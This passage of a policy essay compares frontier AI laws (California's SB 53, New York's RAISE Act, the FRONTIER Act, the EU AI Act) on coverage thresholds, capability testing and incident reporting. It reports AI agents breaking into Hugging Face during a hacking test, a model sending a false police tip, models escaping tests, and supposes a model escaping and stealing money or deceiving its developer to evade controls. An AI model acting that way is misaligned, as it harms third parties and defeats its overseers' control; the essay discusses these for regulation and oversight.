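An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer. Legislators replaced this power with the yearly advice to meet opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the department to consider whether developers could tell before training that they will be covered, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders could verify the result. These criteria are sensible, but they all favour compute over measures that follow danger more closely.

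The department's first report is due by 1 January 2027. If legislators acted on it that year, their changes might take effect in January 2028. At a sixfold improvement per year, a capability that took 10^26 operations at the time of the report would then take about 1.7 × 10^25.

The FRONTIER Act would require the official to set the threshold where it best captures the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking advances in algorithms and hardware into account, but would allow the official only to raise it. If the evidence showed that models trained with 5 × 10^25 operations had become dangerous, the official could describe the problem publicly but would have to wait for Congress to lower the threshold. Reviews would be required only every two years, by which time sixfold annual improvement would have cut the compute needed by a factor of 36.

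There are decent reasons to make the compute threshold easy to raise. Officials may learn that models just above it are harmless, and cheaper chips may push small companies that can't afford the paperwork over it. A rule that only lets officials raise the threshold also stops an agency from extending its own authority without a vote. This is probably the best defence of the clause, but Congress could address that concern less drastically, for instance by letting the agency lower the threshold and giving legislators time to object, roughly as the EU does.

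Lowering the compute threshold would also create problems. To keep covering a capability that takes 10^26 operations to train today, the threshold would have to fall to about 4.6 × 10^23 within three years. Fewer than 50 A100 chips could perform that many operations in a year at full rated speed, so the law would start to cover university laboratories, which the threshold was meant to exempt. It would also cover old models that used a lot of compute inefficiently and are now much less capable than newer ones.

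A legislature could avoid covering the old models by basing the threshold on the date when training began. It could set 10^26 for runs that started in 2026, for example, and a lower figure for each later year. It would be a mistake to fix those figures in advance by formula, so someone has to choose each one after looking at that year's evidence. If the threshold were divided each year by a number in Barnett's range of 3 to 60, the 2028 figure would be somewhere between 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.8 × 10^22. The higher figure would exempt some frontier models if progress is fast, and the lower one would cover an enormous number of ordinary models if it is slow.

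California may rely less on a compute threshold in future. Recommendations announced on 18 November in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) would have the state set baseline standards for all AI companies. Nobody would need to count training operations to apply those standards, but small developers would lose the exemption that made a compute threshold attractive.

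## Would company size or measured capability be a better test?

A legislature could use a developer's accounts or its models' capabilities, instead of training compute, to decide whether to oversee it. Accounts are easy to check but are a poor guide to danger. Capability tests measure danger much more directly, but they are expensive and often miss capabilities, and nobody can run them until a model exists.

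### Regulating the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), makes the fullest argument for basing the test on the company. Its sample clause would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Only work on broad, general-purpose models counts, so a bank that spends heavily on fraud-detection software would not be covered. Because planned spending counts, the law could apply to a newcomer before it finished its first model.

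They argue that much of the risk doesn't come from any single model. A developer might guard a new training method so badly that a hostile state steals it and builds a powerful model of its own. It might fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its security systems. Or it might own two models, one that is very good at acting on its own but lacks dangerous biological knowledge, and a much weaker one that has it. Each model might seem safe when tested separately, but a person or program that could use both might be dangerous.

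The incidents of 2026 mostly support this. The false tip to the Philadelphia police and OpenAI's delay in recognising its own agents' break-in had more to do with how the companies ran their experiments and shared information than with how much computation went into training.

A rule about models also has to define a new model, which is difficult because developers constantly adjust, combine and retrain the ones they have. Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid this problem by having a regulator ask each covered company at regular intervals what new capabilities it had found in anything it was training, storing or running. The company could decide for itself what counted as a separate model.

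They compare AI developers with banks and drug makers. American law regulates many financial businesses at the company level, because their products change quickly and a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe product risky. It approves drugs one at a time, because drug development is slow and a drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after it is made. A frontier developer is more like a bank, since it can change a model or its safeguards at any time after release.

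Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, take a similar view of audits. They want auditors to examine the whole organisation, because harm can arise from the way software, hardware and management interact, even if a model never leaves the company. (Ball and Ramakrishnan are among that paper's many authors, so this is not independent support.)

A spending test would help officials identify which companies to question, but it wouldn't help with the much harder task of judging what goes on inside them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its broad conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. Researchers at both organisations were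 also unsure how to interpret much of it.

### Evasion, and the DeepSeek problem

A company could try to escape a spending test by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking, labour and bankruptcy law already have ways to treat related companies as one. They also expect such attempts to be obvious, because they count only five to ten American companies at the frontier.

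Careless drafting could still help a company evade the law. California's SB 53 adds together the revenue of companies under common control, direct or indirect. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act also counts affiliates, but every part of its definition refers to control through an intermediary. Read literally, the definition leaves out a subsidiary that the developer owns directly. A court might well reject that reading, and Congress could fix the definition with a few words.

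A more serious objection came from Governor Newsom's expert group, which advised against ordinary measures of company size because small organisations can build influential and potentially risky models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were also fairly small by some conventional measures, such as number of employees. A general size test might also catch a huge company in another industry that was only experimenting with AI.

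A threshold based on AI spending deals with the second half of this objection, since it doesn't depend on headcount or unrelated business, but it doesn't deal with DeepSeek. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous capabilities might spread to many developers behind the frontier, and that regulating the biggest spenders would then not be enough. They think it would still be necessary, because the most advanced systems would pose risks of their own. They admit they have no very good answer for the remaining developers beyond heavy investment in society's defences.

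California's legislators left the same gap on purpose. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) includes a finding that models that are made by smaller companies or that are behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may need further legislation.

That future may not be far away. If the cost of training a given capability falls sixfold a year, as estimated for compute, a capability that costs $1 billion today will cost about $170 million in a year and $28 million in two. The biggest spenders will have moved on to something stronger by then, so a spending threshold will still cover the companies where new dangers are likely to appear first, but it will miss companies that can cheaply reproduce older ones. Which matters more depends on the harm, but a model that can help a novice make a pathogen doesn't become safer because better models exist.

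### What a capability test measures

In *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, presents capability thresholds as a compromise between compute thresholds, which are less closely linked to harm, and limits on risk itself, which are harder to apply. Aviation regulators can set an acceptable chance of failure per flight hour because they have long records of how aircraft fail, but nobody has such records for frontier AI. Most developers' safety frameworks therefore use capability thresholds.

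To test whether a model helps people make a biological weapon, evaluators can ask novices to carry out a harmless simulation of the main steps, some with access to the model and some without. The Frontier Model Forum describes the result as the increase in success rate among those with access. To test hacking ability, evaluators can build a simulated company network and let the model attack it. An attack on one such network, "The Last Ones" from the UK AI Security Institute, has 32 steps. According to *How good is Mythos?*, Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all of them in at least one of ten attempts.

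Tests on people can become expensive when the effect being measured is small. Suppose 10% of novices succeed at a task without the model and 30% succeed with it. By a standard statistical calculation, evaluators need about 62 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the model raises the success rate only to 15%, they need almost 700 in each group. At an illustrative cost of $2,000 per person, the total rises from about $250,000 to $2.7 million. The smaller effect is still worth detecting, because it means 50% more novices succeed with the model than without it.

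There are also few people who can do this work. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January that specialised safety evaluators probably had only a few hundred full-time employees between them. The UK institute alone had over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's compute threshold by the end of 2028. Evaluators could not examine all of those thoroughly without growing a great deal, so even a law based on capability would probably need a test that takes less work to decide which models to examine.

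### Why the results are often too low

Suppose that a model can break into a network in 5% of its attempts. If evaluators let it try ten times, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails every time is

0.95^10 ≈ 60%

The evaluators would probably report that the model can't do the task, but an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

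Limited access causes similar errors. A 2024 post on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an earlier Anthropic model, inferred that the UK institute had received only shallow access. The post argued that an evaluator with such access could easily miss dangerous abilities that users would find later, with more time and better techniques. It noted that Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside testers turn safety filters down or off.

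A test can also be too easy. *My picture of the present in AI* reports that METR's old time-horizon benchmark, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete, has mostly stopped distinguishing between the strongest models. Once a model passes nearly every task, its score gives only a minimum estimate of its ability.

Tests can also overstate what a model can do. A model that breaks into an undefended practice network may fail against a real company with a security team. But a success proves that the model can do the task under some conditions, while a failure may only mean that the evaluators didn't try hard enough. A law that applied only after a model had demonstrated a dangerous capability would therefore tend to apply late.

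### Why capability comes too late to govern training

Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that dangerous properties are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. Some of the duties lawmakers want, such as protecting a model's weights from theft, also matter during training, so they can't be triggered by a test result that doesn't exist yet.

The Hugging Face break-in is a difficult case for laws triggered by measured capability, because it happened during a test of hacking ability. If coverage had depended on the result of that test, the law would have applied to the research model only after the break-in.

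Lawmakers could reduce this problem by covering the developer rather than the model. After one of a company's models had shown a dangerous capability, the company would owe duties for all its later models from the start of training. OpenAI would probably have qualified well before July. Developers can also test partly trained versions, and Kaplan notes that they can use pretraining loss to forecast how strong a model will be after the first stage of training. But a company building its first dangerous model would still fall outside the law while training it. It would also have a reason to avoid the test, just as it would if the state acted only on concealed capabilities.

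For these reasons, Ball and Ramakrishnan reject capability as the general test of who owes duties. In a footnote, though, they allow that a law might also cover any developer whose model clearly shows a highly dangerous capability, if lawmakers draft the rule cautiously. This addition is sensible because a spending threshold would cover the large companies early, and evidence of capability could bring in a small one that the threshold missed, though late.

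### Within a year of the best

A law could instead compare each model with its rivals. Brundage and colleagues count a general-purpose system as frontier AI if it performs at least as well as the best systems of a year earlier. Like the moving definition of "frontier" that Toner and Fist preferred, this threshold would rise as the field improved, so nobody would have to amend the law to keep up.

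Applying this definition requires a common scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built one by statistically combining many tests, because most individual benchmarks become too easy within months or years. Epoch AI publishes an index of this kind, on which Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scores about 154, with an uncertainty range of 151.5 to 158.4.

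If the best model today scores 170 and the best score has risen by 15 points in the past year, the legal bar would be 155. A model with Gemini 3 Pro's score and range of uncertainty could be on either side of that bar, so lawyers would have room to dispute whether it had reached it. The range is almost as wide as half a year's progress.

The bar would also depend on the pace of progress. If the best score had risen by only 5 points in the past year, the bar would be 165, and a model scoring 160 would fall outside the definition although it was no less dangerous than before. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add that a specialised model, such as one trained on certain biological data, might be dangerous but do badly on general tests. They chose the definition mainly to keep attention on what systems can do, and accept that thresholds based on compute, revenue or spending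 are often easier to administer.

A developer couldn't be sure before training whether its model would qualify, because that would depend on what its rivals released in the meantime. And if the leading companies keep their best models for internal use, outsiders won't know what the state of the art is.

### Europe's power to designate a model

The EU defines systemic risk by capability and uses compute as a shortcut. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* explains that a model poses systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Officials presume that a model meets this definition if its compute exceeds 10^25 operations. Read literally, the definition is narrower than "within a year of the best", because a model six months behind the leader doesn't match the leader's capabilities.

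The European Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold. It can consider the model's number of parameters, amount of training data, kinds of input and output, test results, and how widely businesses and the public use it. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a candidate, and the provider can challenge the decision. Of the laws and bills compared here, only the EU's lets officials add an unusually capable small model without new legislation.

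It works only if officials find out about the model. Until the Commission can run its own evaluations, it will depend on what the provider, the scientists or other governments tell it.

Europe also has a rule for companies that modify someone else's model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that such a company becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original posed systemic risk, such a provider must meet all the systemic-risk duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The rule exempts the many businesses that make small adjustments. But if the original took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, a company could use almost 10^25 more without becoming a provider, which is enough to change the model a great deal.

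### Three ways to combine compute and money

American lawmakers mostly add a financial test to the compute threshold so that start-ups have fewer legal duties. SB 53's revenue threshold was originally $100 million, to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups, according to a California Assembly analysis. The final law uses $500 million.

- **SB 53.** Every developer of a model above 10^26 operations owes some duties. It owes the heavier ones if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Any revenue counts, including revenue from selling groceries.

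- **The FRONTIER Act (July text).** The compute line is the same. A "large" developer must also have had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending. A "very large" one needs more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. Both figures include affiliates, and officials could raise these thresholds but not lower them.

- **Anthropic's June 2026 proposal.** Anthropic (2026) would cover a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 operations and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. It adds that a capability threshold may make sense later, as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

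The FRONTIER Act's revenue and spending thresholds are totals for the previous 36 months. Averaged over three years, the "large" tier begins at about $17 million in revenue and $333 million in spending a year, and the "very large" tier at about $1.7 billion and $3.3 billion. Comparing the 36-month totals with Anthropic's annual figures makes both tiers' thresholds look much higher than they are.

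Anthropic has an obvious interest in how Congress regulates its competitors. But its compute threshold is a tenth of the American standard and would cover most of the 2026 Claude models that fall below 10^26. A company trying to escape regulation would not have chosen that threshold. Anthropic's revenue threshold, however, has risen since 2025, when its *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* suggested about $100 million.

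### Four developers, five tests

Take four invented developers, all of which sell their models in California, elsewhere in America and in the EU.

- The giant has trained a model with 5 × 10^26 operations. It earns $60 billion a year, a third of it from AI, and spends $15 billion a year on AI development.

- The start-up has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. It spent $2 billion on AI development last year and $3 billion over three years, but has earned only $20 million in that time.

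- The efficient firm earns $10 billion a year from AI and spends $8 billion a year developing it. Its best model took 8 × 10^25 operations, and it has never trained one above 10^26.

- The small laboratory has trained a student model on another company's answers. This took 3 × 10^24 operations, or 7 × 10^24 including the computing that produced the answers. It earns $5 million a year and spends $40 million.

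The table adds Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test to the three combined tests and the EU rule.

| Test | Giant | Start-up | Efficient firm | Small laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over $1 billion a year in AI research spending | Covered | Covered | Covered | Escapes |
| SB 53 | Heavier duties | Lighter duties | Escapes | Escapes |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | "Very large" tier | Lowest tier | Escapes | Escapes |
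| Anthropic's June proposal | Covered | Covered | Covered | Escapes |
| EU AI Act | Systemic-risk duties | Systemic-risk duties | Systemic-risk duties | Basic duties, unless the Commission designates its model |

The start-up avoids the heavier duties in America because both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act impose them only on companies with high revenue. It could spend $20 billion on its next model and stay in the lowest tier, as long as it sold almost nothing. This is hard to justify, because a revenue test is meant to spare companies that can't afford a compliance department, and anyone who can raise $2 billion for research can afford one. The test also does little to address concerns about models that companies keep for their own use, since those earn nothing from customers. Congress could fix this by applying the heavier duties to companies with either high revenue or high spending, as Anthropic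 proposes, instead of requiring both.

The efficient firm is the worst omission, because it is rich, advanced and easy to find, yet has no duties under either American text. Both apply the compute test first, so the firm's money never matters. Lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 operations would cover the firm, and the money test would still protect small companies. A spending test with no compute threshold would also cover it, even if its next model needed only 9 × 10^24 operations. Anthropic's proposal and the EU's presumption would both miss that model.

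None of the spending or compute tests in the table covers the small laboratory. Its model counts as general-purpose in Europe, where the European Commission sets the threshold at 10^23 operations, but the basic duties for such models concern matters such as copyright and documentation. If the laboratory had instead adapted a downloaded model, adding 3 × 10^24 operations to the original's 3 × 10^25, it would not count as a provider, because it would have used only a tenth of the original's compute.

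Most small laboratories are harmless, and a threshold low enough to cover this one would also cover many of them. A power to designate individual models suits the problem better, though it gives officials more discretion and developers less warning. It would work reasonably well for a model the laboratory runs on its own servers, because outsiders could test it after release and the laboratory could still add safeguards. If the laboratory had published the weights, people would have copied them long before the Commission reached a decision.

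## What do duties to publish and report achieve?

The lightest duties in frontier AI law require a developer to publish some information and report other information to officials. California's SB 53 has imposed both duties since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the European Commission has had the power to fine developers since August. None of these duties stops a company from building or releasing a model, so they help only if someone learns something useful from what is disclosed in time and acts on it.

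### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, protects unreleased weights, and handles internal use. The law lets the company decide what the framework says on each subject, so a developer could lawfully set a very high threshold for danger. It could also relax the framework later, as long as it published the new version with a justification within 30 days.

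A developer must publish a report on each new frontier model by the time it releases the model. Smaller frontier developers only have to give basic facts, such as the languages the model supports and its intended uses. Large ones must also summarize their risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. Since the report can appear on release day, outsiders may have no chance to object beforehand.

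A developer needs no such report for a model it keeps in-house, but probably needs one for a limited release. If Claude Mythos Preview took more than 10^26 operations to train, Anthropic would have needed one when it gave the model to outside organisations. The law exempts sharing a model mainly to develop or evaluate it, but those organisations were using Mythos to repair their own software.

Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, either quarterly or on another reasonable schedule they choose. A company that has assessed little therefore has little to send, although its framework is supposed to explain how it assesses these risks.

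Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can sue for it. The penalty clause applies only to large developers. The start-up in the earlier comparison spent $2 billion on AI last year but earned almost nothing, so it would have to report incidents, but SB 53 sets no fine if it fails to do so.

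The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only if it reaches the scale of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. If a model escaped and stole $900 million from banks without injuring anyone, its developer would probably not have to report it, unless the model had also deceived the developer to get around controls.

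SB 53's whistleblower protections have their own definition, which also covers theft of model weights that causes property damage. It isn't clear why legislators wanted the two definitions to differ.

### New York and Europe

New York has copied much of this. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the definitions, requirements and enforcement in California, New York and Illinois as nearly identical. New York mainly adds a shorter deadline of 72 hours and a new oversight office with which large developers must register. The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that registration had opened. Registration gives officials a list of the companies they are supposed to watch. California has no such list, because developers post their frameworks on their own websites and don't file them with the state.

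The EU relies more on reports to officials than on publication. Under the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for the authorities and give other businesses enough information to build on the model safely. They must also publish a summary of their training data. Providers of models with systemic risk have to report serious incidents "without undue delay." A code of practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply, sets out the details. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office their safety framework and a detailed report on each model, and publish summaries of these only where doing so helps to assess or reduce the risks.

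The EU can also impose much larger fines than California. It could fine a developer with $60 billion in annual sales up to $1.8 billion, which is 1,800 times California's maximum for a single violation.

### One stolen model

Suppose a developer with $60 billion in revenue sells its models in California, New York and the EU, and has signed the European code. On Monday 1 March 2027, it discovers that someone has copied the weights of its best model, which took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, but nobody has been hurt so far. On 15 March, it learns that the thieves have used the model to attack a hospital in Rotterdam, and that a patient died because the computers were down.

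| | Theft discovered, 1 March | Death linked to the theft, 15 March | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | No report due | Office of Emergency Services by 30 March; a suitable authority by 16 March if more deaths or serious injuries are imminent | An anonymised summary, probably in January 2028 |
| New York | Probably no report due | Oversight office by 18 March | Whatever the office puts in its yearly report |
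| EU | AI Office by 6 March | AI Office by 25 March, or by 17 March if the attack did serious and irreversible damage to the running of critical infrastructure | Nothing automatically |

CSIS's comparison of the rules found that California and the European code both vary the deadline with the severity of the incident, while New York has a single 72-hour deadline. But the difference of a few days matters less than the two weeks before the death, when California and New York would probably have no right to know about the theft. A warning to hospitals would have been most useful during those two weeks. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would require a report by 4 March, because its definition covers theft of weights whether or not anyone is hurt.

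None of the three jurisdictions requires the developer to tell the public promptly, or to tell the hospital. The authorities could pass on a warning. California's Office of Emergency Services may share incident reports with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets and security. The reports are also exempt from the state's public records law. Legislators worried that publishing them could help attackers or hinder the response. That concern is reasonable in the first few weeks, but less so after the developer has fixed the problem.

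### Why start with disclosure?

Supporters of SB 53 call its approach "trust but verify", a phrase from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) by Governor Newsom's expert group. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, gives the fullest recent defence. It describes an "evidence dilemma": if lawmakers act too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is supposed to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. Because companies hold most of the expertise, the law lets them choose their own precautions but makes them show their reasoning. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three state laws, also supports compulsory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules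 can, although its publisher, the think tank AEI, is usually sceptical of regulation.

Disclosure is also meant to make companies keep their promises. Developers had published safety frameworks before 2026, but a company that ignored its own framework risked little except embarrassment and perhaps a claim that it had deceived its customers. SB 53 makes it a violation for a developer to fail to comply with its framework. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

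This can discourage companies from promising much. Suppose one developer promises ten safety tests and runs nine, while another promises five and runs all five. Only the first has broken the law, even though it did more testing, so a cautious lawyer would advise it to promise less next year. Publication counters this incentive, because journalists, customers and insurers can compare the two frameworks, and a developer that drops half its tests has to publish a justification. Whether that is enough probably depends on how much people outside the industry read these documents. The FRONTIER Act would address the problem more directly by having an official in the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for every framework.

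SB 53 is much weaker on "verify" than on "trust". It gives government bodies few ways to check companies' claims, although Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say the approach empowers them to do so. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports and the attorney general can go to court, but neither can test a model or inspect a company under the statute. Large developers need only disclose how far they used outside evaluators. The Carnegie report itself recommends that California strengthen its capacity to evaluate models.

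### The first year

In February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking it. OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards against models that act deceptively or sabotage safety research if they also carry a high cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune (2026), the group said that GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, had reached the "high" level and that OpenAI had apparently released it without those safeguards. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", but said that the safety report published with the model had clarified that high hacking ability did not by itself require the extra safeguards.

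OpenAI may well have intended this all along, but it wrote the rule and published its explanation along with the product the rule was supposed to govern. If companies can freely explain their own rules this way, a promise in a framework does little to constrain them. A court might ask whether such a clarification is a material change, which would need its own published justification. SB 53 doesn't define "material", so the first case on that question could matter more than the fine.

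The Hugging Face break-in in July was a much bigger test. California decided that it did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), citing Politico, also reports that the incident fell outside the existing disclosure rules. The office of California Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, however, considers it unclear whether any of the past year's incidents were reportable. Either way, people learned about the most serious known incident of the year because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it.

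State officials then turned to older laws. In a letter to OpenAI dated 4 August, state attorneys general raised the intrusion and noted that Hugging Face had counted more than 17,000 actions by OpenAI's agents (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's press release, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the coalition thought OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws. Those laws apply to ordinary businesses in many states and do not depend on how many people a model might kill.

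Outsiders cannot yet count incident reports, because the reports are confidential and the Office of Emergency Services need not produce its first anonymised summary until 1 January 2027. There are so few frontier developers that the office may struggle to describe an incident in any detail without revealing whose it was. Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026), a 9 December review of the law's record, mentions no penalties. It quotes Andrew Doris of the advocacy group Secure AI Project, who thinks SB 53 "may have made Californians somewhat safer, but certainly not safe."

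The law may have done some good out of public view. Officials have presumably received several rounds of summaries on internal use, and having to describe a risk every three months gives a company a reason to investigate it. But only a few officials can read these summaries, so they are not much help to other legislatures, which were supposed to learn from California.

### Fixing the definition

In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law the company had once lobbied against. It wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for potentially serious incidents, which it defined as cases where a model could get past another organisation's security and compromise confidential information. That definition would cover the break-in at Hugging Face but not the false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police, because Claude only filled in a public form.

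Monitoring is expensive. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI said its new safeguards had taken substantial engineering work and delayed research. Darren Kimura, a technology executive, pointed out that OpenAI's competitors may not be able to absorb such costs. OpenAI could therefore gain from the rule it proposed. That is a reason to look closely at who would have to comply, but it is a weak argument against the rule, because a company that can't afford to monitor its agents probably shouldn't be training them to hack. Legislators could phase in the duty for developers below the $500 million threshold.

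Bauer-Kahan introduced a broader bill, Assembly Bill 1, in December. It would lower the threshold for catastrophic risk from more than 50 deaths or serious injuries to one, and would require companies to disclose loss-of-control incidents like the year's break-ins. California Governor Gavin Newsom had recommended wider incident reporting in November. His announcement accused President Trump of "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse," but SB 53, which Newsom signed, also lets each company write its own safety rules.

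If the threshold were lowered to a single serious injury, "catastrophic" would no longer describe the harm very well, and a framework written to prevent mass casualties might have to deal with every accident in which an AI model played a material part. It would be simpler to keep the definition of catastrophic risk and change only the definition of an incident, so that a theft or a loss of control counts even if no one is hurt.

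### Too many reports, or too few?

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha et al., 2024) examines disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and warns that proposed AI rules are often badly matched to the harm they are meant to prevent. Disclosure rules can leave an agency with far more documents than it can read. California has so far received too few, but a broader definition could quickly change that.

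The number of reports depends on whether developers report what a model did or what it tried to do. The governor's office refers to dozens of recent cases in which models escaped from tests and exploited weaknesses elsewhere. An office with 15 staff, which O'Brien and colleagues costed for 100 to 1,000 reports, could easily handle dozens. But suppose five developers each run a million agent tests a month, and in one test out of 10,000 the agent attempts something forbidden and fails. If developers had to report each attempt separately, officials would receive 500 reports a month, or 6,000 a year. That is six times the most the office could handle, and nearly all would describe controls that worked.

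Developers could instead report successful escapes and thefts immediately and send a table of failed attempts every quarter. The table would show whether attempts were becoming more common, which would tend to be harder to see in 6,000 separate forms. Developers would need to use the same definition of an attempt, or one with poor monitoring would look safer than one that caught every attempt.

### What companies can black out

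Developers may redact the documents they publish under SB 53 to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Each of these grounds is sensible, but together they cover most of what an expert would like to see, such as exactly how a model failed a biological test or which security measures protect its weights. Redactions of this kind removed most of the best evidence from METR's published assessment of Anthropic.

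SB 53 limits this a little. A developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full version for five years. The attorney general could presumably demand that version in a lawsuit, but the law doesn't entitle officials to see it routinely. The European arrangement is better in this respect because the AI Office receives detail that the public does not, though outsiders then have to trust the office to read it carefully.

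### When does compelled disclosure violate free speech?

The US First Amendment protects companies from being forced to speak as well as from being silenced. Courts are fairly lenient when the government requires a company to state plain, uncontroversial facts about a product, such as its ingredients, but much stricter when it requires the company to express an opinion.

Two 2024 decisions by the federal appeals court that covers California suggest where SB 53 could be vulnerable. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court blocked a rule that social media companies report to the state how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and extremism. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it blocked a requirement that online businesses assess how their services might expose children to harmful content and plan how to reduce the risk. The state argued that those assessments were confidential, but the court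 still treated them as compelled speech, so a duty to report may be blocked even if the reports are kept from the public.

A developer challenging SB 53 could argue that "catastrophic risk" is a contested idea, and that the state is forcing developers to give an opinion on a political controversy. The state would have some good answers. Both of the blocked rules concerned lawful speech that a government might want to suppress, whereas SB 53 concerns weapons, hacking and loss of control. Banks, drug makers and chemical companies have long had to tell the government about the dangers of what they do. Developers also write their own frameworks, so they choose most of the words.

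Some of these duties are more open to legal challenge than others. A court would probably uphold a duty to report that someone copied a model's weights on 1 March, because the report states a fact. A compulsory judgement about whether a model's benefits outweigh its risks is closer to an opinion. Lawmakers who want a disclosure law to survive in court should therefore ask for test results, dates and numbers where possible. These are also more useful to officials than general statements about a company's commitment to safety.

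### How much of the work is AI doing?

Existing duties mostly depend on a release, an incident or a risk assessment. A company could hand most of its research to its own models without any of these happening. This worries people who fear recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors faster than anyone can check them. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed in October 2026 that developers disclose how they use AI to develop new models. At the time, a federal task force under Jay Clayton was working out how the government should deal with developers. California's November recommendations also include transparency about automated AI research.

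This kind of disclosure is only useful if everyone measures the same thing. Suppose that writing code takes up 40% of researchers' time, and that AI makes it ten times faster but doesn't affect anything else. A project that used to take 100 days now takes

60 + 40/10 = 64 days

so research is about 1.6 times as fast. The company could truthfully announce that AI writes 90% of its code, which sounds dramatic, or that research has sped up by a little over half, which sounds modest. If AI later made the other 60 days ten times faster too, the project would take 10 days. The share of code written by AI might hardly change, although the company would be moving more than six times as fast as before.

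A regulator would therefore want companies to report several figures regularly: how long standard projects take with and without AI, what share of computing power goes to research that no person directs, and how much of the resulting work people still review. These figures would be valuable to rivals, so companies would have a strong case for sending them in confidence. The case for collecting them early is that a regulator can see a trend only if its records begin before the trend becomes alarming. The duty would also add little work, at least for companies that already measure their own progress.

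### Should federal law displace state law?

According to Lori Trahan's office, the July version of the FRONTIER Act would preempt state law only on the subjects the bill itself regulates. States could not impose new obligations on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk from frontier AI, third-party audits and verification, or incident reporting. The office names the laws in California, New York and Illinois as the preemption clause's targets. States would keep their general laws, their rules on how people and businesses use AI, their laws protecting children, and control over their own agencies' purchases. State attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports and to enforce the federal duties.

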